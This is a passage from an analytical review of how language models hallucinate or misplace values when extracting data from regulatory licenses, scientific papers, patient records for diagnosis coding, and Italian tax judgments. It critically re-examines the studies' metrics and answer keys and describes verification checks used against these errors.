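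| Water, non-producing | 11,510 | Blank |
| Total water received | 60,922 | 11,510 |
| Hydrocarbons skimmed | 17 | 60,922 |
| Tolerance | 25 | 17 |
| Excess returned to leases | 0 | 25 |

These examples are weak evidence of how common each error is, because Zhang and colleagues chose them as illustrations. Every number in Gemma's output appears on the form, so a search for invented values would miss the error, but checking the arithmetic would reveal it because the total is smaller than the amount on the first line.

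## Regulatory filings and scientific papers: invented values and misplaced ones

Most business forms print a label next to each value. But in a license or a scientific paper, a number may be in one paragraph and the dam, device or patient group it describes in another, so a model can easily assign the number to the wrong one. Recent studies suggest that stronger models misplace numbers in this way more often than they invent them, although few studies count the two errors separately.

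### Seventeen facts about a dam

In *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025), Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested seven open-weight models on US hydropower licenses. A license typically lasts 30 to 50 years and sets conditions such as the minimum flow the operator must maintain. The researchers picked two licenses at random for each year from 2014 to 2017 and cut them into 209 overlapping chunks of 1,000 words. For each chunk, each model had to fill in 17 fields, including the dam's name, its county, reservoir levels and generating capacity, and return null for anything the chunk didn't contain.

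The table gives the results when a single prompt asked for all 17 fields.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Llama 1B | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3B | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Llama 70B | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Rule-based program | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

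The three smallest models did much worse than the other four, and worse than a conventional program built on hand-written patterns. Yoon and colleagues put the threshold at 14 billion parameters, but they tested no models between 3 and 14 billion, so the improvement could begin anywhere in that range.

### High recall as a sign of hallucination

Yoon and colleagues interpret the small models' near-perfect recall as a sign of hallucination. Recall alone can't show this, because a flawless extractor would also score 1, but recall and precision together can. If the study used the usual definitions, dividing recall by precision gives the number of values a model returned for each value that exists, which is between 4.5 and 5.2 for the three smallest models. Each field in a chunk holds at most one value, so more than three quarters of the values they returned must have gone into fields that the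 answer key leaves blank.

That is strong evidence that the models overfill fields, but it doesn't prove that they invent values. The rule-based program also had low precision, and it picks out text from the document, so its errors are probably real text in the wrong field. A small language model could make the same mistake, such as entering the normal reservoir level as the maximum. Some values marked wrong may also be correct, because OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the answer key with instructions to return null for anything ambiguous. If it skipped a real value, a model that found that value would be marked wrong.

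The study's perfect recall scores are even less trustworthy. Yoon and colleagues had each model review its own answers and reject those the text didn't support. Qwen 14B's recall rose from 0.49 to 1.00 after this step, even in the strictest version, which rejected 91% of its values. Removing values can't uncover missing ones, so recall should have stayed the same or fallen. The calculation must have used a different set of existing values, perhaps only those that survived the review, which would guarantee a perfect score.

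This affects one of the study's main conclusions, that self-review starts to work at 14 billion parameters. The strict review raised Qwen 14B's F1 from 0.55 to 0.64, but its precision fell from 0.63 to 0.47. If recall had stayed at 0.49, F1 would have dropped to 0.48.

All seven models had an F1 of zero on two fields, the mean and the peak annual flow. Yoon and colleagues say that the documents consistently lack this information and treat the zeros as clear cases of hallucination. But when a field has no correct values to find, a model that invents one value gets the same zero as a model that invents 200. A model that correctly returns null every time has an F1 of 0 divided by 0, which many programs also report as zero.

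The combined scores for the four flow fields suggest that the models behaved very differently. About 91% of the flow values from gpt-oss-20b were correct, compared with 1.5% of those from Llama 1B. Unless the combined score leaves out the two absent fields, gpt-oss-20b can't have invented many values for them.

To settle the question, someone would have to check by hand which fields are blank in each chunk and count how many of those each model filled. Searching the license for each of those values would then separate invented numbers, which appear nowhere in it, from real numbers put in the wrong field.

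### From single facts to linked ones

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies to estimate an effect more precisely than any single study could. Every result taken from a paper has to stay linked to the variables, statistical method and conditions that produced it. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested how well models preserve these links by asking for more of them at each step.

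The test uses 52 papers from five fields, including research on how a hotel's characteristics relate to its energy use. The easiest queries are for one property, such as the country of the study. Harder ones are for pairs of variables, such as floor area (the independent variable, or predictor) and energy use (the dependent variable, or outcome). The hardest is for each pair with the statistical method, any special conditions and the effect size, such as a correlation of 0.6. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right and comes from the right paper.

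The scores below are averages for GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Qwen3-VL 235B.

| What the model had to extract | F1 |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 |
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| Population studied | 0.35 |
| All variables | 0.44 |
| Dependent variables only | 0.42 |
| Independent variables only | 0.37 |
| Each variable with its scale and unit | 0.25 |
| Pairs of independent and dependent variables | 0.26 |
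| Pairs with the statistical method | 0.21 |
| Pairs with method, conditions and effect size | 0.00 |

The final zero is probably too low. Tan and D'Souza also report an average recall of 0.45 on the same task for papers with one to five results and 0.32 for papers with 31 or more. The zero and these averages can't both be right unless the second analysis accepted looser matches. The decline over the earlier steps doesn't depend on the zero, although part of that decline is expected when an answer needs several correct parts. A single annotator wrote the answer key, and nobody checked it independently.

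Tan and D'Souza then looked at the incorrect answers. In the three tasks that involve pairs, 15.5% of the incorrect answers had the independent and dependent variables exactly reversed. In the two hardest tasks, with one paper per prompt, 21.6% contained a real pair of variables attached to the wrong method, effect size or condition. This second error was most common in papers that use the same variables in several analyses. Tan and D'Souza conclude that the models recognize the individual items but fail to keep them together. Their counts only partly support this, because most incorrect answers fall into neither group.

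Both models scored higher when given one paper at a time than when given all the papers of a field in one prompt. Qwen3-VL's average score fell from 0.35 to 0.18 and GPT-5.2's from 0.28 to 0.24.

Extraction can be far more accurate when a document describes only one thing. In *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two inexpensive models extract data from 30 vehicle recall notices. Human reviewers gave 720 field ratings, of which 98.6% were "fully correct". The notices are also short, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of links, but a model has few chances to misplace a manufacturer's name when the notice mentions only one manufacturer.

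### How a misplaced number changes a pooled result

Suppose three trials compare a blood-pressure drug with a placebo. The drug lowers systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood-pressure readings, by 6 points more than the placebo in a trial of 100 people, by 4 in another trial of 100 and by 5 in a trial of 200. A simple pooled estimate weights each difference by the number of participants:

pooled difference = (100 × −6 + 100 × −4 + 200 × −5) / 400 = −5.0

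Now suppose a model extracts the first two trials correctly but makes a mistake with the third.

| Entry for the third trial | Value used | Pooled difference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −5 | −5.0 |
| Left out | None | −5.0 |
| Wrong outcome (diastolic pressure) | −2 | −3.5 |
| Wrong method (not adjusted for age) | −8 | −6.5 |
| Wrong group (drug and placebo reversed) | +5 | 0.0 |

Leaving out the trial makes the estimate less certain but doesn't change it here, because the other two trials also average −5. Each misplaced value shifts the estimate, and reversing the groups makes an effective drug look ineffective. Real meta-analyses usually weight trials by the precision of their estimates, but a wrong value distorts the result in the same way.

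Some reversals matter less. The correlation between floor area and energy use is the same whichever variable comes first, so some of the reversed pairs that Tan and D'Souza found would not change a pooled correlation. They would still make a regression coefficient wrong, because it gives the change in one variable per unit of the other.

Small errors also spoil simple statistics. When Tan and D'Souza asked how many studies had more than 100 participants, the models were right in only 20% of cases. In their nine medical papers, the mean sample size depends heavily on one study. The sample sizes add up to 1,391,776, which gives a mean of about 155,000, but that study accounts for 1,323,052. Without it, the mean falls to about 8,600.

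### Two databases of solar cells

Perovskite solar cells absorb light with a thin layer of crystalline material. A paper often compares several cells that differ in one ingredient or processing step, so a database has to match each efficiency to the right recipe. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes PERLA, which extends a hand-built database that stopped in 2021. PERLA uses Claude Sonnet 4 to extract the data and has added 7,816 cells from 2,582 publications.

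Shabih and colleagues report a precision above 90%, based on 20 papers describing 101 cells. Their results for individual fields vary much more.

| Field | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Material of a layer | 98.7% | 86.6% |
| Efficiency | 95.0% | 88.5% |
| Voltage | 94.4% | 50.8% |
| Temperature of a processing step | 82.8% | 24.2% |
| Duration of a processing step | 79.3% | 23.4% |
| Humidity during a stability test | 80.0% | 7.4% |

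Omission is therefore the main problem, partly because PERLA doesn't read figures or supplementary files. The precision scores don't measure how often the model invents values for fields that should be blank. As Shabih and colleagues describe the test, it compares only fields filled in both the answer key and the model's record, so inventing a humidity value that the paper never gives would not lower the score.

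PERLA instead tries to remove inventions before they reach the database. Software searches the paper for each extracted number, allowing for rounding and different units, and deletes any number it can't find. This does nothing about a real number attached to the wrong cell, so a second check uses the physics of solar cells. Under standard light, with current in milliamps per square centimeter and voltage in volts:

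efficiency (%) = current density × voltage × fill factor (%) / 100

The fill factor compares a cell's maximum power with the product of its current and voltage limits. Suppose one cell has a current density of 25, a voltage of 1.10 and a fill factor of 80%, which gives an efficiency of 22.0%. If the model takes the voltage of 1.05 from the next cell in the table, the formula gives 21.0%. The difference exceeds the permitted 0.2 points, so the software discards the entry. But if the model attaches all four numbers from the second cell to the first cell's recipe, the numbers are still consistent and the software doesn't catch the error.

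About 82% of the entries in the hand-built database pass this check, compared with 99.6% of PERLA's. PERLA had already removed entries that failed, so the difference doesn't show that the model is more accurate than people. But people do find the task difficult. Thirteen experts who annotated papers for the project fully agreed in only 13% of cases. They often disagreed because a paragraph described several cells without making clear which number belonged to which cell.

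Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifiedLab*, built a second perovskite database, from 10,258 papers, and their tests give a better idea of how common each kind of error is. They had 18 models fill in 97 fields for the most efficient cell in each of 100 papers, and compared the results with answers from experts. In a sample with one model's record for each paper, the 9,700 fields break down as follows:

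| Result | Fields | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 4,622 | |
| Correct null | 3,107 | |
| Omitted value | 1,100 | 56% |
| Wrong value where one exists | 548 | 28% |
| Value in a field that should be blank | 323 | 16% |

The models filled about 9% of the fields that should have been blank. This is an upper limit on the rate of invention in those fields, because some of the 323 values may belong to another cell in the same paper. Omissions are common in the sample partly because two open-weight models left most fields empty. For most of the commercial models, wrong values were the most common error.

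Yao and colleagues also found that the type of error depended on the field being extracted. The models did best on values that a paper states once. They did worst on lists and sequences tied to a particular layer or cell, where they usually returned something wrong instead of a null. In fields about stability tests, they usually erred by inventing a condition that the paper didn't specify. Detailed instructions improved every model overall but made results worse for some fields, including the gas surrounding the cell at each processing step. The instructions explain how to write a value, which doesn't help a model identify the step it belongs to.

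Two language models checked the records in the full database, including GPT-5 mini, the model that had written the records. Yao and colleagues rated stability the least reliable category and left it out of their own analyses.

### What people corrected in the cold-spray data

Cold spraying builds up or repairs metal parts by firing powder at a surface faster than the speed of sound. *HUGO-CS* (Price, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compiles 4,383 experiments from 1,124 sources, with up to 144 fields for each. OpenAI's o4-mini extracted the data, and people redid the extraction for the papers where errors looked most likely. On average, a person took 91 minutes per paper and the model took 2.4.

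To measure accuracy on the papers that nobody had flagged, Price and colleagues picked 20 at random and extracted the data by hand. They found 80 experiments. The model had returned 77, of which 69 matched, so its precision was 90% and its recall 86%.

Two papers appear to account for all eight extra records. In the first, the model split six experiments into twelve records by recording strength and hardness separately. In the second, it extracted two results that the paper had quoted from earlier work. All these numbers were real measurements, so the model doesn't seem to have invented any of the eight records. But an analysis that used them would count six experiments as twelve, and might count the quoted results twice.

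Individual fields were less accurate, with 85% precision and 79% recall among fields with a value. Price and colleagues don't say how many of the wrong values were invented. One frequent but harmless error was filling fields for "other" information with summaries of what the model had already entered elsewhere.

Human reviewers mostly added missing data. The model's first pass found 3,366 experiments. Reviewers added 1,148, removed 127 and revised or confirmed another 617. Almost half of the additions came from papers that the software had flagged because their results seemed to be in figures, which the model couldn't read. Since the review concentrated on papers with suspected gaps, these totals overstate how common omissions were relative to other errors. In the 20 randomly chosen papers, reviewers added 11 experiments and removed 8.

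Some misplaced values got past the review. One paper reported tests on strips of ordinary metal with a cold-sprayed coating on each side, and the language model recorded their strength as that of pure cold-sprayed material. The researchers noticed the error only later, when they used the data to build a predictive model and the values looked odd.

### Models and human reviewers

A systematic review collects all the studies on a question, and two people often extract the data independently, then resolve their differences. Several teams have tested whether a language model could replace one of them. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (2025) compared a version of ChatGPT with human reviewers on two health reviews. The model was right and the human wrong in 14 fields (3.25%) of the first review and 4 (1.16%) of the second. These are minimum error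 rates for the humans because they exclude fields that both got wrong.

Models generally make more errors than that. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* (2025), 5.2% of the model's 484 data points were completely false, and another 2.5% were incomplete or missing. False answers were more common when the paper didn't report the item. The two studies used different papers and scoring rules, so the gap between model and human error rates is only a rough guide. Results also depend on the subject. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (2026), a test in health economics, reports that an average of 13% of extractions were incorrect, and 25% for costs.

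The study of the customized ChatGPT found that its most common error was to report "not specified" for information that was in the source paper. When it entered something wrong, it had usually taken real data from another part of the paper, for example by giving the number of participants at the start of a study as the number at follow-up. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on orthopedic studies and found a similar problem. Most errors were minor omissions, but the models sometimes confused a patient's first and repeat operations when recording which surgical technique was used in each.

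Some wrong values are invented rather than misplaced. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, tested ChatGPT and Elicit, a research tool, and found seven invented values, equal to 4% of the extracted data. Precision was between about 89% and 92%, so invented values may have made up a third or more of the wrong ones.

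Models tend to be weakest at extracting outcome data, which a meta-analysis depends on most. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026), GPT-4o extracted 82% of entries about a study's background without error, but only 64% of entries about its outcomes. A review team could therefore let a model extract the country and study design, and have two people extract the results.

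Helms Andersen and colleagues suggest that a model replace the second extractor while a person compares the two sets of data. This makes better use of a model than asking it to check a person's work. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* reports that, in the test where a model missed all 40 entries that researchers had moved to the wrong row or column, it also accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates and three of four random passages of text. The model approved almost everything. If it instead extracts the data independently, its results will at least differ from the person's whenever only one of them is wrong.

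## Assigning diagnosis codes and other labels to patient records

Labels are harder to check than an extracted voltage or sample size because they often don't appear in the document, so a reader can't search for them. When a patient leaves a US hospital, professional coders read the discharge summary, a doctor's account of the stay, and assign codes from ICD-10-CM, the US version of the International Classification of Diseases. If the doctor wrote "acute appendicitis", the coder enters K35.80. Hospitals use the more than 70,000 codes for billing, and researchers use them to track disease.

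A model that assigns diagnosis codes has to identify the conditions the record supports and write the right code for each, so it can hallucinate in two ways. It can write a nonexistent code, such as K35.85, or an unsupported code, which is on the list of valid codes but has no basis in the record. An example of the second is K35.80 for a patient whose record contains no sign of appendicitis. Restricting the output to the list eliminates nonexistent codes but not unsupported ones, and can even lead to more unsupported codes if the list has no escape value, such as "none of these".

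Researchers can count nonexistent codes by comparing the output with the list of valid codes. Unsupported codes are much harder to count, because a real code can also be wrong for other reasons. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) calls nonexistent codes "Type I" hallucinations and all other incorrect codes "Type II". By that definition, a model that reads about appendicitis and picks the code for the wrong type is hallucinating, though most people would call this a misclassification.

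### Codes from short descriptions

An influential early test used code descriptions instead of patient records. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) collected the distinct billing codes that a New York hospital system had used over twelve months, then gave four models the official description of each code and asked for the code. GPT-4 did best, but it matched only 33.9% of 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes, 45.9% of 7,697 codes from the older ICD-9-CM list and 49.8% of 3,673 procedure codes.

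The next table divides the ICD-10-CM answers into three groups. The last two columns follow from the published shares of wrong answers.

| Model | Exact match | Real but wrong code | Nonexistent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33.9% | 53.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.2% | 67.6% | 14.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 4.8% | 59.5% | 35.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.5% | 68.6% | 29.8% |

Soroush and colleagues report nonexistent codes as a share of wrong codes: 18.5% for GPT-4 and 17.3% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 looks slightly better on that measure only because it made so many other mistakes. Most of the wrong codes from all four models were real codes. Deleting every nonexistent code from GPT-4's output would raise the share of correct codes from 34% to only 39%.

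The first characters of a code follow a system (K stands for digestive diseases), but the rest is largely arbitrary, like the birthdays in the analysis by Kalai and colleagues. The three stronger models were most likely to make errors after the third character. Models should also do better on codes that appear often in their training data, and they did. GPT-4 matched 75.5% of the codes in a sample of 200 that favored frequently used codes. Two physicians reviewed its 46 wrong codes in that sample and judged about 5 equivalent to the right one and 6 correct but too general.

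These models are now old and could not look anything up. The task was also artificial, and Mount Sinai, the hospital system behind the study, cautioned that models could do worse in practice.

### Codes from full discharge summaries

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston hospital. The models had to link phrases in each summary to SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary that gives each finding, procedure or body part a numeric code. In one version of the test, the prompt marked the phrases and every marked phrase had a code in the answer key, so the model only had to supply the codes.

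| Model | Right, per 100 phrases | Real but wrong | Nonexistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 | 41 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 42 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 56 | 14 |

The count of nonexistent codes is reliable because it requires only the official list. Whether the other codes are right or wrong is less certain, because Emtelligent's software produced much of the answer key. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells that software for this task, and they concede that using it for the answer key favors their own product.

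Their paper also gives a range of 20% to 55% for nonexistent codes, but this counts each distinct code once, however often a model wrote it. Nonexistent codes made up 11% to 19% of all the codes that the models wrote without a lookup.

The models failed to recall codes that existed, whereas a model that invents a purchase-order number has no right answer to find. They had the most trouble with common abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV and RDW. For MCV, GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote 787-2, which is a correct code for that test in a different vocabulary, LOINC. The Claude models tended to write outdated codes or numbers that merely looked like SNOMED codes. Software could catch most of these invented numbers without a list of valid codes, because a SNOMED code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits. In most of the tests, this digit was wrong in more than 99% of the nonexistent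 codes.

Even when a model knows the diagnosis, it can have serious trouble writing the code from memory. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a test in which a model could obtain the official descriptions of all the correct ICD-10 codes but not the codes themselves. Its F1 was only 44%. The paper's example of a hallucinated code is M54.50, where the answer key has M54.5. But M54.50 is a real code for low back pain, one of three that replaced M54.5 in the US list in October 2021. The model may have learned a newer edition than the one used for the answer key.

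### What a lookup changes

Born and colleagues also tested a method in which the model picked out a phrase, software found the five SNOMED names closest to it in meaning, and the model selected one. Nonexistent codes almost disappeared. GPT-5.2 wrote none, and each Claude model wrote one.

The effect on accuracy is unclear because two measures moved in opposite directions. F1 fell from 44–61% to 19–23%, but the overlap between the text the models labeled and the text labeled in the answer key, averaged over codes, rose from 5–9% to 12–15%. The higher F1 scores look suspicious because GPT-5.2 had a recall of 45% when it had to find the phrases itself, but coded only 30% correctly when the prompt marked them. The scoring may have given credit for finding a phrase even if its code was wrong.

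Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer comparison in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*. They gave models 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and tools for searching the official ICD-10-CM index, tables and guidelines. The software rejected any code that had not come up in a search, so the models could not assign nonexistent codes. Three of the models also coded the same summaries from memory. Each cell in the table gives F1 without the tools, then with them.

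| Model | Rare codes | Uncommon codes | Common codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.2% → 35.4% | 28.5% → 42.5% | 49.8% → 57.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 15.3% → 28.1% | 31.4% → 36.4% | 56.6% → 54.6% |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 13.4% → 30.4% | 28.8% → 35.7% | 51.3% → 55.4% |

The tools roughly doubled F1 on rare codes but made much less difference to common ones, which the models were more likely to have memorized. Part of the gain probably comes from blocking nonexistent codes. Yock and colleagues sorted wrong codes by how often they appear in a set of training records, so a nonexistent code, which never appears, would count as rare. Claude's precision on rare codes rose from 13% to 32%, while its recall rose only from 32% to 40%.

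Even with this safeguard, only 36% to 56% of the codes that the six models in the study submitted were in the answer key. The safeguard can also cause omissions, because a model can't submit a code that its searches didn't return. Searches had never returned 66% to 86% of the injury and cause-of-injury codes that the models missed.

Giving a model the list of codes as a file constrains it much less than enforcing the list. Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues had GPT-5 assign German procedure codes to 100 reports of brain tumor operations, each about 500 words long (*Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, 2026). They tried several attachments and counted a code as a hallucination if it didn't exist or didn't match the operation.

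| Files attached | Reports coded correctly | Hallucinations in 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 105 |
| The official catalogue (662 pages) | 44 | 51 |
| Example phrases from 50 earlier reports | 70 | 2 |
| Rules for coding these operations | 79 | 8 |
| All three | 86 | 6 |

The catalogue halved the number of hallucinations but did not increase the number of correctly coded reports. (The paper also counts 66 incorrectly coded reports in each of the first two groups, so one of the figures must be wrong.) Rules that explain when each code applies helped far more. They were practical here because all the patients had the same type of operation, whereas a general hospital would need rules for thousands of codes.

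### Wrong codes that may not be hallucinations

A real code that isn't in the answer key may still be supported by the record. Yock and colleagues describe a patient whose doctors suspected colitis or appendicitis and who had a history of sleep apnea. Claude Opus 4.6 submitted codes for all three. The answer key omits sleep apnea because the hospital's coders left out past conditions that did not need treatment during the stay. The sleep apnea code therefore counts as an error, although the record clearly mentions the condition.

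*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) reports similar errors. Models often coded a symptom that a diagnosis already explained, such as difficulty walking in a patient with a displaced spinal disc. They also coded suspected conditions in outpatient records, where the rules permit only confirmed ones. These codes break the rules but have some basis in the record.

The answer key can also contain codes that the record doesn't support. According to *From Documents to Spans* (2026), hospital staff assigned some MIMIC-IV codes from notes that the database doesn't include. A model that guesses such a code gets credit for it, while a model that uses only the available text loses recall.

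Comparing language models with conventional classifiers gives some idea of how much of the error is specific to text generation. PLM-ICD is a neural network that scores every code on a fixed list and returns those above a threshold, so it cannot produce a nonexistent code. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares PLM-ICD with small Qwen models on full discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, with invalid codes removed before scoring.

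| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, best prompt | 24.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on coded summaries | 58.5% | 46.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, with added reinforcement learning | 63.7% | 54.2% | 58.6% |
| PLM-ICD | 62.4% | 57.0% | 59.6% |

After training, about 36% of the language model's codes were real but not in the answer key, compared with 38% for PLM-ICD, an ordinary classifier. Both systems face the same difficult task and the same imperfect answer key, which is a more likely explanation for these errors than hallucination alone. If all the errors were hallucinations, the classifier would hallucinate as much as the language model.

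The code strings also seem to matter less after training. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) trained the same Qwen model to write identifiers based on meaning, which software then converted to ICD codes. F1 rose only from 58.2% to 59.5%.

The reinforcement learning used the F1 of each summary's codes as its reward. With an F1 of about 59%, adding a code raises the score if the code is more than about 30% likely to be right, so this reward encourages some guessing. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* argues that extra codes are preferable to missing ones because human coders can delete an extra code more easily than they can notice an omission, which assumes that somebody checks the output.

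Many wrong codes are close to the right one. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* (2025) reports that, on full clinical notes, a fine-tuned model matched 69.2% of codes exactly and 88.9% by broader category, so almost two thirds of its errors were in the right category. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports a similar gap on synthetic notes, with an F1 of 0.70 for exact codes and 0.86 for categories.

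A wrong code in the right category can still contain a hallucination if it specifies something the record doesn't. ICD-10-CM includes many "unspecified" codes for records that lack a detail, such as K35.80 (unspecified acute appendicitis). These codes let a coder leave the detail out, but not express doubt about the condition itself.

Scores can be much higher when the task requires less detail. In *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), models coded only certain symptoms, and only the first three characters of each code counted. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B reached an F1 of 0.87 on 500 notes. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.69, and 41% of its codes were wrong even on this simpler task.

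### Long records and a summary tool in seven hospitals

None of these studies compares scores for short and long records. The closest evidence comes from the trained model, which matched 69.2% of codes on full notes and more than 97% when given only a description of the diagnosis. But the two tasks differ in more than length, because with a full note the model also has to combine details from several sections and decide which conditions to code.

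A hospital may use a tool that selects part of a long record and summarizes it. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes Bodanki and colleagues' evaluation of Epic IP Insights, a generative tool built into the records software of a seven-hospital system. The researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters. On average, the tool had used only 5.8% of the available notes. Any fact that appears only in the unused notes would be missing from the summaries, but hospital notes often repeat one another, so the tool didn't necessarily miss 94% of the important facts.

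The researchers built an AI detector to measure hallucination. It split each summary into individual facts and flagged those it classified as hallucinated. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 facts in an average summary. The "twelve percent of time" in the headline is therefore the share of facts flagged, and most summaries could contain at least one flagged fact.

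The exact hallucination rate depends on the detector's accuracy. Physicians checked its decisions on 295 facts from five summaries and agreed with all but nine (96.95%). If the detector made mistakes at the same rate elsewhere, the true hallucination rate would be about 9% if all the mistakes were false alarms and about 15% if they were all missed hallucinations. Five summaries are also a small sample for validating a tool in seven hospitals.

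The evaluation did not test coding, so its 12% figure isn't comparable with the rates of nonexistent codes. But a coder who relied on such a summary could assign a code that the record doesn't support without making a mistake themselves. The researchers also compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, and the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of pairs. The choice of codes could therefore depend on which version the coder read.

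### How to isolate unsupported labels

*Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models on choosing primary care codes from search results. Almost all the codes they chose existed, and 28 of the models had a best F1 score above 0.8. But the models rarely declined to choose a code, and some assigned one even to unintelligible text. This is good evidence that looking codes up doesn't stop models from assigning labels the input doesn't support, although it doesn't show how often this happens with real records.

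The earnings-call claims in HALC-Bench do something similar with long documents outside medicine, because any verdict other than "not mentioned" is an unsupported label.

Asking the model for evidence is another partial test. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.63 when the model also had to locate the text that supported each code. Some of its correct codes may therefore have been guesses, though a model can also read a record correctly and cite the wrong sentence.

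A better experiment would use two copies of each record. Coders would first mark every passage that supports a particular diagnosis, then remove those passages from one copy. The model would code both copies from the same enforced list, with "insufficient evidence" as a permitted answer. Suppose that 200 records describe appendicitis, and the results are as follows:

| Model's answer | Original record | Evidence removed |
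|---|---|---|
| The right appendicitis code | 150 | 6 |
| Another appendicitis code | 30 | 4 |
| No appendicitis code | 20 | 190 |

The 30 wrong codes for the original records would count as misclassifications (15%), the 20 missing codes as omissions (10%), and the 10 appendicitis codes for the edited records as unsupported codes (5%). Running PLM-ICD on the same copies would show whether a language model assigns unsupported codes more often than a conventional classifier. The coders would also have to reread the edited copies, because a surgeon's note about removing the appendix would still be good evidence of appendicitis.

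## Checking extracted values against the source

A hospital can't have coders prepare two copies of every record, so a working system needs to check each document automatically. Legal citations are a good place to start because, unlike a diagnosis code, a citation extracted from a judgment should appear in its text.

### Legal issues from 328,605 judgments

For *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), Piccioli, Santin and colleagues retrieved 401,349 Italian tax court decisions and removed those that were very short or ended without a ruling on the dispute. They gave the remaining 328,605 to DeepSeek V3, an inexpensive general-purpose model, which identified the main legal issues in each judgment, usually one or two. For each issue, it wrote a record in XML, which labels every value with its field name. In one case, the issue was whether a snail farmer could deduct the VAT on a tractor bought before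 the farm produced anything. The record contains that question, the outcome, the side it favors, the facts, the legal references, the judge's reasoning and a summary.

When a judgment's reasoning is longer than 4,100 characters, the model first lists the issues and then fills in most of the other fields in a separate call for each one. A single call produced records that were too brief and left out some issues.

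Software then checks that it can read the XML and that the record fits the schema. Fewer than 3% of records fail the first check and fewer than 5% fail the second. The model redoes the failed records until they pass.

The schema check validates only the form of a record and doesn't compare it with the judgment. It requires each legal reference to have one of four types, such as legislation or case law, but the reference itself can be any text. If the model changed Supreme Court ruling 26689/2022 to 26698/2022, the record would still pass. A record that wrongly named the tax authority as the winner of the tractor case would also pass, because "tax authority" is a permitted value.

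### Searching the judgment for each citation

A third check therefore searches the judgment for each extracted reference. It first looks for the same wording, ignoring spaces, punctuation and capital letters. If that fails, a program called Linkoln converts the references in both texts to standard identifiers, so that different ways of citing the same law match. If that also fails, the check looks for the reference's number and year within 100 characters of each other. The software deletes any reference that fails all three tests.

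Legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number or year. The software keeps a principle only if its wording appears in the judgment and it matches one of the 182 principles on a list that two tax law experts compiled.

The same two experts tested the check on 50 randomly chosen judgments.

| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 264 | 228 |
| Hallucinated | 31 (11.7%) | 2 (0.9%) |
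| Valid | 233 | 226 |

Twelve of the 31 were phrases that appear in the judgment but that the model wrongly listed as legal principles. The model invented the other 19, or 7% of the 264 citations. Among references other than principles, it hallucinated 11 of 235 (4.7%).

The two that survived were made-up court rulings. Their numbers and years appear in the judgment, but they name the wrong court, and the search checks only the number and year. An invented ruling can also survive if the model lists it in the same entry as a genuine one, because the software deletes an entry only when it rejects every ruling in it.

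If these rates hold for the whole collection, the check reduced the number of hallucinated citations from about 200,000 to 13,000 and deleted about 46,000 valid ones. The test had only 50 judgments, so the number of hallucinated citations remaining is very uncertain and could be as high as 34,000.

### Accuracy and cost

To measure accuracy, the experts read each judgment and listed its issues before looking at the model's output. Both annotated the same 20 judgments, and they split the other 30. Only 4 of the model's 78 issues were absent from the judgments. The model found only 70% of one expert's issues and 82% of the other's, partly because the prompt asked for just one or two issues per judgment. The experts didn't fully agree on how to divide a judgment into issues either, and the F1 between their lists was 88%.

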